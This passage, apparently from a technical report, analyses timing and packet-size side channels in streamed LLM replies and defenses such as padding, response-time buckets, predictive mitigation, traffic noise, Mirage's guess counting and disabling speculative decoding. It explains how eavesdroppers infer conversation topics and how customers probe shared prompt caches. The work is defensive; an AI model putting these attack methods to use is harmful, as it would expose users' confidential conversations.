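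Injection lowered the attack's AUPRC against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3% when the attacker used both packet sizes and the gaps between packets. This model is not a typical case, because McDonald and Bar Or highlighted it for being very vulnerable and for remaining so under every defense they tried. They also tested timing and sizes separately on eight services.

| Service | Timing only, before and after | Sizes only, before and after |
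|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 3 mini | 70.4% → 66.7% | 90.0% → 72.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 from Microsoft | 63.7% → 60.9% | 87.8% → 70.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano from OpenAI | 77.1% → 72.0% | 95.1% → 84.3% |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% → 64.6% | 95.3% → 88.6% |
| GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 79.6% → 75.9% | 98.2% → 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano from Microsoft | 83.6% → 75.9% | 86.6% → 83.1% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 81.1% → 77.2% | 80.5% → 79.4% |
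| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.2% → 81.7% | 81.0% → 81.7% |

Dummy packets are a weak defense against timing attacks. They reduced the attacks' success by at most 7.7 percentage points, and by almost nothing for Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They worked better against attacks that use packet sizes, but hardly at all for Claude and Gemini, which already sent several tokens per message. McDonald and Bar Or think injecting dummy packets probably makes the attack ineffective in practice, but they acknowledge that it protects only partially. These gains are modest for a defense that doubles or triples traffic. Padding every packet to a constant length would remove the size differences completely, and on a service with short drafts it would probably use less bandwidth than dummy packets.

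### From Cloudflare's field to OpenAI's

*What Was Your Prompt?* recommends random padding as the first countermeasure against the token-length attack, which was reported to the affected companies on February 1, 2024. According to the paper, most of the companies fixed their systems within a month, but Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource never replied. The attack became public on March 14.

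Cloudflare announced its fix at the same time. Its servers stream each piece of text as a small structured record, and the company added a field called "p" to each record that holds a string of random length. In its sample of seven messages, the strings range from 2 to 37 characters. Existing client software ignores the field, so customers did not have to change anything. Cloudflare also added the padding to AI Gateway, which relays requests to other companies' models, so its users get padding even if the original provider offers none. The strings in the sample all run through the alphabet in the same order, so if a later component compressed the stream before encrypting it, most of the difference in length would disappear.

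OpenAI took longer to protect its API. According to *NetEcho*, OpenAI and other vendors padded only their own chatbots' traffic because API traffic often carried several tokens per packet. McDonald and Bar Or still found OpenAI's API highly vulnerable in 2025 and began notifying providers in June. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not answer.

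OpenAI's fix adds a field called "obfuscation" to each streamed message, and Microsoft adopted the same design for the models it hosts on Azure. Mistral added a parameter called "p", as Cloudflare had done. According to OpenAI's API reference, the "obfuscation" field is on by default, adds a small amount of data and is meant "to normalize payload sizes". Developers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can turn it off to save bandwidth, and a later version of the reference still lists this option.

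The word "normalize" could mean padding every message to the same size, which is constant padding. But McDonald and Bar Or describe the fields at both OpenAI and Microsoft as having random length. Their tests on Microsoft's version fit that description, because the attack remained quite successful.

For other large providers, the protection depends on the product. *NetEcho* reported in October 2025 that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots combined grouping with padding, so an observer saw only a few packets of several thousand bytes. The APIs for the same models relied on groups of about two tokens. Of the seven types of deployment it examined, *NetEcho* considered only the vendors' own chatbots fully defended.

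*NetEcho* also describes padding as harder to deploy than Cloudflare does. Many companies copy the format of OpenAI's API, and a provider that changes the format risks breaking its customers' software. Cloudflare's experience suggests that adding a field is usually harmless, and it should be safer still now that OpenAI has added one. A more persistent problem is that another company building a chatbot on the provider's API can undo padding, just as it can undo grouping. *NetEcho* tested such a chatbot, built on a vLLM server with speculative decoding and padding. Using traffic from the user's connection, a classifier identified the medical topic of a conversation 91.6% of the time.

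### What padding leaves visible

Padding packets with extra bytes does not change when they leave. In their analysis of encrypted traffic, Liu and colleagues define a size-padding defense as one that changes packet sizes but not timing or direction. Padding therefore does not hide early exit, which shows only in the timing.

Traffic with Microsoft's padding still leaks a good deal of information. McDonald and Bar Or collected new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Azure with the obfuscation field on and off. Padding lowered the AUPRC of an attack that used both packet sizes and the gaps between packets from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the remaining success to timing and to cumulative sizes, because random filler partly averages out over a reply's many packets. In their earlier tests on the same hosted model, an attack that used gaps alone scored as high as 81.8%, so constant padding might not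 have lowered the score much below that.

Padding replies also does not change the size of the user's request. Pouryousef and colleagues used request traffic alone to sort prompts into six categories and were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The typical encrypted request ranged from 78 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another. Each category had only ten prompts, so the result may exaggerate how well length predicts the subject. A provider that wants to hide the subject would still need the user's software to pad requests too.

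Teams of AI agents leak even more through the structure of their work. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded groups of two to five agents working on ten types of task, such as fixing software bugs or analyzing contracts. Using all traffic features, a classifier identified the type of task about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without the features related to packet size and data volume, it still succeeded 54.0% of the time for agents that communicated directly and 58.7% for those coordinated by a central planner. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that padding packet sizes alone would not hide what such agents are doing.

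McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless believe that random padding weakens the attack enough that it probably no longer poses a practical risk, at least with current techniques. Microsoft, their employer, says the same about its own fix. An attacker looking for one conversation in 10,000 can tolerate very few false alarms, so even a modest loss of accuracy can make the attack useless for surveillance. But the attack's AUPRC of 92.9% against padded traffic doesn't establish that this has happened. In the original tests, the attack scored almost the same, 93.4%, against Microsoft's unpadded GPT-4o mini, and it was still projected to find 5% of the target conversations on that service without a false alarm. The two scores come from separate data collections and are not directly comparable. McDonald and Bar Or could test their claim by calculating the same precision figures for the padded traffic.

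## The case for rounding response times up and capping the total leak

Padding hides how much text each packet holds, and a fixed clock hides when each token was ready, but an observer can still see how long the whole reply took. To hide the total time completely, a provider would have to make every reply last as long as the slowest one. If most replies take five seconds and the longest takes 64, every reply would have to take 64 seconds.

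If this is impractical, a provider can instead decide how many bits a reply's timing may reveal and prove that it reveals no more. The simplest way is to allow only a few response times, called buckets. When the model finishes a reply, the gateway rounds the response time up to the next bucket by holding the reply until then. The number of buckets limits the leak regardless of how the model behaves or how good the attacker's classifier is.

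### Choosing the buckets

Suppose the permitted times are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds. If a reply takes 9 or 15 seconds, the system releases it at 16 seconds. There are seven possible times, so a response time reveals at most $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits. Rounding up at most doubles the response time for replies that take a second or more. If true times are spread evenly between neighboring permitted times, replies take a third longer on average.

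| Permitted times | Number of buckets | Largest leak per reply | Largest increase for replies of 1 s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 s only | 1 | 0 bits | 64 times as long |
| 1, 4, 16 and 64 s | 4 | 2 bits | 4 times as long |
| 1 to 64 s, doubling | 7 | 2.81 bits | twice as long |
| 1 to 64 s, each 1.41 times the last | 13 | 3.70 bits | 1.41 times as long |
| Every whole second up to 64 | 64 | 6 bits | 1 second longer |

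Going from one bucket to four saves most users a lot of time and raises the cap on the leak by two bits. Going from seven to 13 raises it by less than one bit. A provider can also choose the boundaries that cause the least delay. For a given number of buckets, Doychev uses the measured distribution of response times to find the boundaries with the lowest average time. Like the tick rate of a fixed clock, the boundaries must not depend on individual replies.

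If only one of 50 medical questions ever takes more than 32 seconds to answer, a reply in the last bucket identifies that question with certainty, even though the limit of 2.81 bits still holds. If a reply is unfinished after 64 seconds, the gateway has to cut it off or move it to a further bucket, because sending it as soon as it is ready would reveal its exact response time.

The same idea works for individual tokens when a server holds each early exit until the full network would have finished, so every token's time falls into a single bucket.

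### Closing the connection late

On the 20 ms clock, reply A ended at 500 ms and reply B at 540 ms. If the first bucket is one second, the gateway keeps the clock running after the last token and sends dummy messages until 1,000 ms. Both replies then consist of 49 equal messages, 20 ms apart, so an observer cannot distinguish them. Every 24-token reply ends by 960 ms, so all of them produce the same trace, and the limit on the leak from such a reply falls from 4.6 bits to zero.

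Longer replies still leak a little. A service that streams for up to 64 seconds on the same clock has about 3,200 possible end times, which can reveal up to 11.6 bits. Rounding end times up to the seven doubling buckets lowers this limit to 2.81 bits.

Someone reading the stream doesn't wait any longer, because the last word still appears at 500 or 540 ms and only the connection closes later. The provider has to send the dummy messages, which can double the number of messages, and keep connections open longer.

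Without streaming, the user waits for the full rounded time. Reply A is ready at 320 ms and reply B at 480 ms, but both arrive at 1,000 ms. A reply that is ready at 33 seconds arrives at 64 seconds. The gateway also has to round up the reply's size, because the exact size would reveal its length.

Software that acts on a streamed reply faces a similar wait. A coding agent can learn from a marker inside the encrypted text that the reply is complete at 500 ms. But if it sends its next request immediately, an observer can infer from that request when the reply ended, so the agent has to wait until the connection closes. A person usually pauses to read and type before sending another message, so the timing of that message reveals much less about when the reply ended.

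### What repeated measurements add

The limit of 2.81 bits applies to one reply. In general, 100 replies can reveal 100 times as much, or 281 bits. A much lower limit is available when all the measurements concern the same secret and the attacker has no influence over them. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, studied this case for a server that uses one secret key to decrypt many messages. As Doychev restates their result, $n$ measurements with $b$ buckets reveal at most

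$$(b-1)\log_2(n+1)$$

bits. If the measurements are independent, their order carries no information about the key, so only the number of measurements in each bucket matters. Each of the first $b-1$ buckets can contain between 0 and $n$ measurements, and the last contains whatever remains. There are therefore at most $(n+1)^{b-1}$ possible results.

With seven buckets, 100 measurements reveal at most 40 bits, and 10,000 reveal at most 80. Multiplying the maximum for one measurement by 10,000 would give about 28,000 bits. For fewer than six measurements, multiplication gives the smaller maximum.

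Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, derived tighter limits on min-entropy leakage. They also proved that if a public-key system hides every property of a message from someone without the key, then using buckets together with blinding keeps those properties hidden under timing attacks.

With blinding, the server combines each message with a fresh random number before decrypting it and removes the number afterwards. The decryption time then depends only on the key and a random input that the attacker cannot choose. The bound also assumes that earlier decryptions do not affect later ones, for example by leaving data in a cache.

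A language model has no equivalent of blinding, because it has to process the words the user wrote. The bound could apply if a patient asked exactly the same question many times and the model drew each answer independently. But in a normal conversation the questions differ, so it matters which reply fell into which bucket, and the limit returns to 2.81 bits per reply.

In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* (2019), Terauchi and Antonopoulos proved that buckets alone can fail completely. In their example, a system holds an $n$-bit secret, and the attacker may ask about any bit. The system always returns the same answer but takes longer if that bit is 1. Even with two buckets, the smallest number that can leak anything, $n$ requests reveal the whole secret. For a 128-bit key, the formula for blinded systems would have limited the leak to at most seven bits.

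Buckets can still make such an attack much harder. Terauchi and Antonopoulos also analyze a login program that compares a guess with the password one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The running time shows how many leading bits are correct, so an attacker needs no more than 128 guesses to find a 128-bit password. With four equal buckets, the attacker learns something only after getting a block of 32 bits right, which takes on the order of $2^{32}$ (about four billion) guesses. This is still far fewer than the $2^{128}$ needed without timing information.

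They prove that buckets protect a system if its running time doesn't depend on anything the attacker chooses and its ordinary output is safe. Someone who only watches a patient's network traffic doesn't choose the questions, but an attacker can choose some of the model's input by sending test prompts to a shared server as a customer or by planting text on a web page that the model will read.

### Why a few bits matter more for a diagnosis than for a key

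Much of the argument for tolerating a small leak comes from cryptography, where the defender can make the secret larger. Doychev models the choice of a defense as a game in which the defender chooses a key length and a number of buckets, and the attacker then divides limited time between measuring timings and searching for the key. The defender wants the fastest combination that keeps the chance of a successful attack below a fixed level. For ElGamal, a standard encryption method, Doychev finds settings where a system with a small leak and a longer key is faster than one with no leak, and just as secure.

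A single response time rounded to one of seven buckets can leak up to 2.81 bits. Losing that much of a 256-bit key would make no practical difference, but it is about half of the 5.64 bits needed to identify one of 50 equally likely questions. It can raise an attacker's chance of guessing the right question from 2% to 14%. A chatbot user also cannot compensate for the leak by making a diagnosis longer, as one could with a key. A provider should therefore set the limit on the total leak according to how many plausible secrets there are. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a test was positive, that may leave room for only one bucket.

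A cap on the total leak has the same problem. Suppose a provider allows each customer 20 bits. Seven replies, each rounded up to one of seven buckets, could leak 19.7 bits, and every later reply would have to take the full 64 seconds. The budget would last longer if replies that took the expected time did not count against it.

### Predictive mitigation

In 2010, Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed a method for this called predictive mitigation. The gateway releases messages on a schedule that the attacker may know. As long as a message is ready at each scheduled time, the attacker learns nothing from the timing. If no message is ready, the gateway sends nothing, which reveals a missed prediction. It then switches to a slower schedule to make further misses less likely.

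In the simplest version, the gateway starts with an interval of $q$ seconds and doubles it after every miss. The intervals grow so quickly that $N$ misses take at least $(2^N - 1)q$ seconds. In a running time of $T$ seconds there can be at most $\log_2(T/q + 1)$ misses. Each can occur at no more than $T/q$ scheduled times, or not at all, so the total leak is at most

$$\left(\log_2\left(\frac{T}{q} + 1\right)\right)^2 \text{ bits.}$$

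With a starting interval of 10 ms, the limit on the total leak is 99 bits for ten seconds, 341 for an hour and 531 for a day. A day is 8,640 times as long as ten seconds, but the limit is only about five times as high. An undefended server that produces one to five tokens in each 40 ms verification step could reveal about five million bits in a day.

This version suits a program that produces output continuously. A chatbot produces no output between requests, and the gateway would count each gap as a series of misses. After an idle hour, the interval could be close to an hour.

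In 2011, the same three researchers extended the method to services that answer requests from many clients. Their main change was to let predictions depend on any public information, such as a request's arrival time and type. The schedule can then restart with each request while the gateway keeps a record of earlier misses. If each request also has a maximum time, the total leak grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

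The seven buckets show how this works. At first, the gateway predicts that every reply will be ready after one second. When a reply is late, the prediction rises to two seconds or more, and it never comes down again. The prediction can rise only six times. For each rise, the observer learns at most which of $M$ requests caused it, so the total is limited to

$$6\log_2(M+1) \text{ bits.}$$

For a million requests this comes to about 120 bits, while rounding each of a million replies up to its own bucket could reveal 2.8 million. But once one reply takes more than 32 seconds, every later reply takes 64. A provider could keep separate predictions for public types of request, each with its own allowance of bits, or reset the predictions once a day, which starts a new allowance. Neither helps much when reply lengths vary as widely as a chatbot's, because a long reply will soon push the prediction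 back up.

Applying the method to token release can make a reply end much later than it would with dummies, even though time per token varies less than total time. On the running example's server, the gateway could start with a 20 ms interval and send no dummies. Reply A has a token ready at every tick and ends at 500 ms, as it did on the fixed clock. Reply B has no second token ready at 60 ms, so the interval rises to 40 ms. A token is ready at every tick after that, but the reply ends at 980 ms, compared with 540 ms with dummies.

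A 24-token reply has 13 possible traces under this rule, because its only miss can occur at any of 12 ticks or not at all. This limits the leak to 3.7 bits, slightly less than the 4.6 bits for the fixed 20 ms clock. But an observer can still tell reply A from reply B at the second tick, and reply B takes longer than the 960 ms it would need without speculative decoding. If the gateway kept the slower interval for later replies, their gaps would leak nothing more, but all those replies would lose the speed-up. Dummies add little overhead to a token stream, so a fixed clock with dummies is usually the better choice.

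### Adding noise to the amount of traffic

Another way to limit the leak is to let traffic follow the data but blur the connection with random noise. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, built a system that does this for video and web traffic. It consists of two gateways, for example one at a hospital and one at a video service, with an encrypted tunnel between them. Each gateway collects outgoing data in a queue and repeats three steps at fixed intervals:

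1. It measures how many bytes are in the queue.
2. It adds a random number, positive or negative, drawn from a normal distribution.
3. It sends the resulting number of bytes. If this is more than the queue holds, it adds dummy data. If it is less, the rest has to wait.

Positive noise therefore costs bandwidth, and negative noise causes delay.

The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, a standard that researchers originally developed for publishing statistics from databases. For two streams $s$ and $s'$ and any set $R$ of possible traces, it requires

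$$P(R \mid s) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \mid s') + \delta.$$

Apart from a small failure probability $\delta$, no trace can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for one stream as for the other. This factor is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the streams look identical. The guarantee holds whatever classifier the attacker uses and whatever else they know.

The full guarantee covers only neighboring streams, which differ by no more than $\Delta$ bytes within any period of $W$ seconds. Sabzi and colleagues set these values to 2.5 MB and five seconds for video, which covered 99% of the differences in their data. Streams that differ by more get a weaker guarantee. The gateway also discards any data that has waited longer than $W$, so a language model provider would need to make $W$ long enough to avoid losing text.

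The guarantee weakens as a stream continues, roughly in proportion to the square root of its length. With an interval of one second and $\varepsilon = 1$ for each five-second period, $\varepsilon$ reaches 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. At 8.92, a trace can be about 7,500 times as likely for one video as for another, so the limit is barely useful.

A strong guarantee also requires a lot of noise. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 1 over four intervals, the standard deviation has to be 18 MB, more than ten times the size of the largest five-second video segment. Reducing it to less than 0.3 MB raises $\varepsilon$ to 200. Sabzi and colleagues found that their best classifier, which told 40 videos apart with 99% accuracy on unprotected traffic, still failed at this noise level and at values of $\varepsilon$ up to 1,000. They acknowledge that a value around 200 offers no meaningful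 theoretical guarantee. At practical noise levels, the evidence for NetShaper therefore comes from failed attacks, as it does for random padding.

NetShaper's delays are moderate. With 128 clients requesting 1.4 kB objects, the average response took 30 ms when the gateway sent data every 10 ms, and 77 ms when it sent data every 100 ms. The server handled 30,000 such requests a second, the same as without NetShaper. For 1.4 MB objects, throughput fell from 800 to 700 requests a second. Each video segment arrived well within the five seconds it took to play the previous one.

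Token streams gain little from this method because their peak rate is so low. On the server in the running example, two replies can differ by up to 100 tokens a second, or about 450 bytes of text. The formula that NetShaper uses for its noise is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_T}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta_T}},$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ and $\delta_T$ apply to a single interval. With $\varepsilon_T = 1$ and $\delta_T = 10^{-6}$, the standard deviation is about 2.4 kB per interval. If the gateway sends data every 100 ms, it never has more than 15 new tokens to send, which fit into 300 bytes at 20 bytes each. Sending 300 bytes every time would use less data than the noise and leak nothing except when the stream ends.

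Noise makes more sense when many streams share one tunnel, because the gateway adds the same amount no matter how many streams there are. A hospital whose staff all used one chatbot provider could spread the extra traffic over hundreds of conversations, but both the hospital and the provider would have to run a gateway.

### Counting an attacker's guesses

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang limit the leak by watching for signs of an attack. Their system protects cached prompts from a customer who knows how someone else's confidential prompt begins and wants to learn what comes next. The attacker sends the known opening repeatedly, each time with a different guess at the continuation. If the first token arrives unusually fast, someone else has probably used that continuation.

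The usual remedy, isolation, gives each customer a separate cache, so the server has to process the same opening again for every customer. Mirage keeps the shared cache and scores each account on the continuations it tries after a sensitive opening. Each new continuation adds one point, exact repeats add nothing, and the score decays by 0.5% a second. The first attempt goes through at normal speed, but a second one soon afterwards raises the score above the limit, and the gateway begins to delay replies. If the account then makes no further attempts, the score takes about 138 seconds to fall back to the limit. Anonymous users share one score, so opening many connections does not help an attacker.

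During this lockdown, the gateway makes every reply look like one to an uncached prompt. It continually measures how long uncached prompts of various lengths take to get their first token. It then holds each reply for the time within which about 97% of uncached prompts would get theirs, plus a safety margin. So cached prompts and nearly all uncached ones get their first token after the same delay, apart from up to 10 ms of random variation. When several guesses arrive together, the gateway releases the replies in random order, because a server that handles cached prompts first would otherwise reveal the right guess through the order of its replies.

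The gateway has to delay the whole stream, because delaying only the first token would still reveal that a prompt was cached. In Yan and Zhang's figures for Llama-3-8B, a cached prompt gets its first token after about 150 ms, and the gateway aims to release it at 418 ms. Suppose the model produces another token every 40 ms. If the gateway held back only the first token, six more would be waiting behind it by 418 ms. All seven would leave in a burst, followed by the next token only 12 ms later. A reply to an uncached prompt would instead start with a single token at 418 ms and continue with one every 40 ms. Mirage avoids this difference by delaying every token by the same 268 ms, so the tokens leave at 418, 458 and 498 ms, and so on.

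Yan and Zhang tested three published attacks on three models. On DeepSeek-14B, an attack that recovers the next token of a prompt succeeded 92.4% of the time without a defense and 0.2% with Mirage. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an attack based on the order of replies fell from 81.8% to zero. Isolation was about as effective as Mirage.

A small difference between cached and uncached prompts remains. Yan and Zhang gave an attacker 20 measurements of each prompt and trained a classifier to separate the two kinds. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that it ranked a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculate that this leaks at most 0.06 bits per attempt, or about 17 attempts per bit.

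This figure is an estimate from one classifier, not an upper limit. It comes from Qwen1.5-1.8B, the smallest model, on which the next-token attack succeeded only 6.2% of the time even without a defense. On DeepSeek-14B, a classifier that used only the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63. The same conversion gives 0.26 bits, so an attacker might need only about four attempts per bit. The conversion is rough because Yan and Zhang's formula is meant for a classifier's accuracy, not its AUC.

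On Llama-3-8B, a classifier that used only the gaps after the first token reached an AUC of 0.90 without a defense and 0.53 with Mirage. This drop is hard to explain, because the part of Mirage that adds the same delay to every token leaves the gaps unchanged. Yan and Zhang say that the gateway matches its delays to the current server load, but that would affect the first token and not the gaps. The improvement may come from another part of the system or from differences between the test runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, providers should not assume that Mirage removes information from the gaps.

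The performance results are more convincing. A legitimate first request to a cached prompt took 150 ms with Mirage and 149 ms without it. Delaying every sensitive request would have raised this to 417 ms. Because the delay happens at the gateway, the GPU stays free for other requests. On Llama-3-8B, a server with isolated caches handled at most about 14 requests a second, and Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many.

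The next table shows the time to first token when 64 customers shared one sensitive opening on that model. For this test, Yan and Zhang gave all customers a shared score, so Mirage also delayed many legitimate requests.

| Defense | 8 requests a second | 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| A separate cache for each customer | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
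| Separate caches for sensitive prompts only | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |

The defenses perform almost equally at the lower load, but at the higher load users wait about three times as long under isolation as under Mirage, because the server spends so much time reprocessing the same opening.

An attacker can try to avoid the lockdown by waiting several minutes between guesses. This succeeded 76.5% of the time in a simulation that favored the attacker by assuming the confidential prompt stayed in the cache throughout. A busy server would probably have removed it. A provider that does not want to rely on the prompt being removed can delay even the first request, but then every legitimate user of a sensitive prompt has to wait too.

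Counting guesses cannot stop an attacker who only records another person's traffic, because that attacker sends no requests. The provider instead has to limit what each reply reveals from the start.

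## The case for switching off speculation and early exit for sensitive customers

A provider can switch off speculative decoding and early exit, so that the model never produces the timing pattern that the defenses described so far try to hide. Each run of the model then yields exactly one token, and every token passes through every layer, so easy and hard text take the same time. Even a much better classifier has no sequence of yields to work with, and the provider does not have to choose a tick rate, a group size or a set of buckets. An observer who bypasses the gateway and measures the processor directly also loses the signal. Only the customers who need this protection have to give up speed for it.

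In the running example, both 24-token replies would take 24 steps. If a step still took 40 ms, each reply would deliver one token every 40 ms and end at 960 ms. The 22.5-bit limit for the pattern of yields would fall to zero. Tokens would still differ in length, so the gateway would have to pad them, but each packet would need room for one token instead of five.

In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) compared three ordinary image classifiers, which do the same work for every image, with classifiers that adapt their work to the image. They measured response times over a local network and trained an attacker to guess from them what each image showed. Against the ordinary classifiers, the attacker correctly guessed whether a skin mole was malignant 46.5% to 50.0% of the time, where chance is 50%, and which of three age groups a face belonged to 31.6%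 to 34.6% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. Against the adaptive classifiers, accuracy reached 72.3% for moles and 45.7% for faces.

### Separate servers and mixed batches

Operators of vLLM, the open-source serving program, set the drafting method and draft length in the command that launches the server, as vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation shows. The simplest way to exempt some customers is therefore to run two pools of servers, one with speculation and one without, and have the gateway assign each customer to a pool. Each pool needs its own copies of the model and its own spare capacity for busy periods. If a model occupies four GPUs, even a single sensitive customer requires four GPUs around the clock.

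Sharing servers avoids this waste. A GPU normally processes a batch of requests in each run. A request with speculation enters the run with its newest token and several drafted ones, while a request without it enters with only its newest token. An older answer in a vLLM forum thread, *Improving Speculative Decoding for Beginning Tokens & Structured Output*, describes a rule that would allow both kinds in one batch: all requests must have the same draft length or a draft length of zero. The answer adds that finer control for individual requests was still under discussion.

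In a mixed batch, a private customer, whose speculation is switched off, still has to wait for the other customers' drafts. Suppose the drafting model takes an eighth as long per token as the main model and drafts three tokens. A step then takes $1 + 3/8 = 1.375$ times as long as a step without drafting. The private customer gets only one token per step, so their text arrives more slowly than it would on a server where nobody speculates. If the other customers' drafts vary in length, the gaps between the private customer's packets vary too. This variation can reveal something about the other customers' text, but not about the private customer's.

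vLLM can already reduce drafting to zero, but it does so according to load. In an example from vLLM's documentation, the server drafts three tokens with up to 64 simultaneous requests, one token with 65 to 128, and none with 129 to 512. An earlier setting, vLLM's "disable_by_batch_size", stopped speculation for newly arriving requests when the server was busy. Neither rule is a privacy control. A hospital on such a server would have protection in the busiest hours and lose it at night.

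Newer speed-ups make the amount of computation depend more closely on the text. In August 2026, vLLM's developers described a method that scores each drafted token's chance of acceptance and decides at every step how much of the draft to verify. SGLang, another open-source serving program, by default reshapes its drafts as it generates a reply. A private mode has to switch off these adjustments as well as the drafting.

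The operator also has to keep the sensitive customer's text out of other customers' drafts. One of vLLM's drafting methods looks for matching text in a global store, which holds up to 10,000 earlier requests by default. If a hospital's requests go into the store, another customer whose text matches them may get faster replies, even though the hospital's own replies no longer use speculation. The operator can prevent this by setting the store's size to zero.

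A provider can switch off early exit for one customer by setting the confidence threshold for that customer's requests too high for any intermediate layer to meet. This doesn't require a separate copy of the model.

Customers of a hosted service cannot inspect these settings, but they can test them roughly. They can ask for the first 50 numbers in order and then for 50 random numbers, as Carlini and Nasr did, and compare the speed of the two replies. A clear difference would show that some speed-up is still active, but equal speeds in one test would not prove that every speed-up is off.

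### How much speed a reply loses

Suppose each drafted token passes with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and the server drafts $k$ tokens per step. The step always yields one token. It yields a second if the first drafted token passes, which has probability $\alpha$, a third if the first two pass, which has probability $\alpha^2$, and so on. The expected number of tokens is

$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^k = \frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}.$$

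With $\alpha = 0.8$ and four drafted tokens, this comes to 3.36 tokens per step. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises it only to 4.33, and no draft length can raise it above five.

Drafting also takes time. If drafting one token takes a fraction $c$ of the time of a main-model run, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{(1-\alpha)(kc+1)}.$$

For $c = 0.05$, the four-token draft makes replies 2.8 times as fast, so switching speculation off would turn a 5-second reply into a 14-second one.

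A high acceptance rate does not guarantee a large speed-up. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?*, tested two pairs of models on school mathematics problems. With a 70-billion-parameter main model, 75% of the drafted tokens passed and $c$ was about 0.125. With an 8-billion-parameter main model, 81% passed but $c$ was about 0.375, because the drafting model was large relative to the main one. With these acceptance rates as $\alpha$ and three-token drafts, the formula gives speed-ups of 2.0 for the larger model and 1.4 for the smaller, so a customer of the larger model would lose more speed by switching speculation off.

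The loss of speed also depends on the customer's task. When a model edits code, much of the output repeats the input, so a drafting method that copies matching text can do very well. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that this method sometimes got more than 15 tokens accepted in a step and was up to twice as effective as learned drafting methods on requests with heavy overlap. These bursts are also easy to spot in a traffic trace, so the customers who lose the most speed in a private mode may be those whose traffic reveals the most without it.

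### Why the loss is smaller on a busy server

The formula assumes that verifying a whole draft takes no longer than generating one token. This is roughly true on a lightly loaded GPU, which spends most of each run reading the model's weights from memory and has arithmetic capacity to spare. On a busy GPU, the drafted tokens compete with other customers' tokens for the same capacity, and every rejected token wastes some of it.

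Let $v$ be the time of a verification run divided by the time of an ordinary run at the same load. The speed-up is then

$$S = \frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{(1-\alpha)(kc+v)}.$$

In the example with four drafted tokens, $S$ falls from 2.8 to 1.5 if verification takes twice as long as an ordinary run. At $v = 3.16$ speculation no longer helps, and above that it slows the server down.

Measurements show the same trend. The table gives speed-ups relative to the same server without speculation. Batch size is the number of requests the GPU processes together.

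| Method and task | One request | Many requests |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, 8B model, mathematics | 1.73× | 1.21× at 128 |
| EAGLE, 8B model, chat | 1.68× | 1.61× at 32 |
| EAGLE, 70B model, chat | 1.96× | 1.72× at 32 |
| EAGLE-3, 21-token draft trees, 8B model, mathematics | 1.85× | below 1× at 64 |
| DICE, 27B model, mixed tasks | 2.7–3.2× | 1.2–1.3× at 64 |

The first four rows come from Liu, Yu and colleagues, who used vLLM for the first three and SGLang for the fourth. A draft tree offers the main model several alternative continuations at once. With 21 drafted tokens per step, the main model rejected more than 90% of them in the mathematics test. This did little harm with one request, but with 64 requests it made the server slower than it was without speculation. Simple three-token drafts were faster than no speculation throughout.

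The last row comes from *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026). Its method, DICE, draws the random numbers for verification in advance, so the server can prepare the continuations these numbers make most likely. DICE was the fastest method in the paper's comparison at every load. Two other recent methods were slower than no speculation at 64 simultaneous requests.

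Red Hat (2026), which sells software built on vLLM, reports an exception. On gpt-oss-120B, a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, speculation kept increasing throughput and reducing delay with up to 200 simultaneous requests. On code-heavy work it cut the cost per million output tokens by 19.4%, so switching it off would raise that cost by about 24%. A provider has to measure its own model to find out how much a private mode would cost.

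The extra GPU time across the whole service also depends on how much of the work runs in private mode. If a fraction $f$ of the work gives up a speed-up of $S$, total GPU time rises by a fraction $f(S-1)$. With a tenth of the work in private mode, the rise is 20% for a threefold speed-up and 2% for a speed-up of 1.2. The threefold figures come from nearly idle servers, where GPU time is not scarce. When the servers are full, the speed-up is usually much smaller. At quiet times, the main loss is therefore that the customer waits longer.

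### Lost GPU time or added waiting time

A fixed-rate gateway delays replies about as much as switching speculation off, but uses less GPU time. With a 40 ms clock, both replies in the running example end at 960 ms, as they do without speculation. But the model generates reply A in eight steps and reply B in twelve, instead of 24 each, which frees the GPU for other requests sooner. The saving is smaller on a busy server, where verification steps take longer, but it disappears only when speculation is no longer worthwhile.

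The gateway can also recover some of the speed. With a 20 ms clock, it delivers the two replies in 500 and 540 ms, but it sends a few dummies and leaks up to 4.6 bits. Switching speculation off allows no such intermediate setting.

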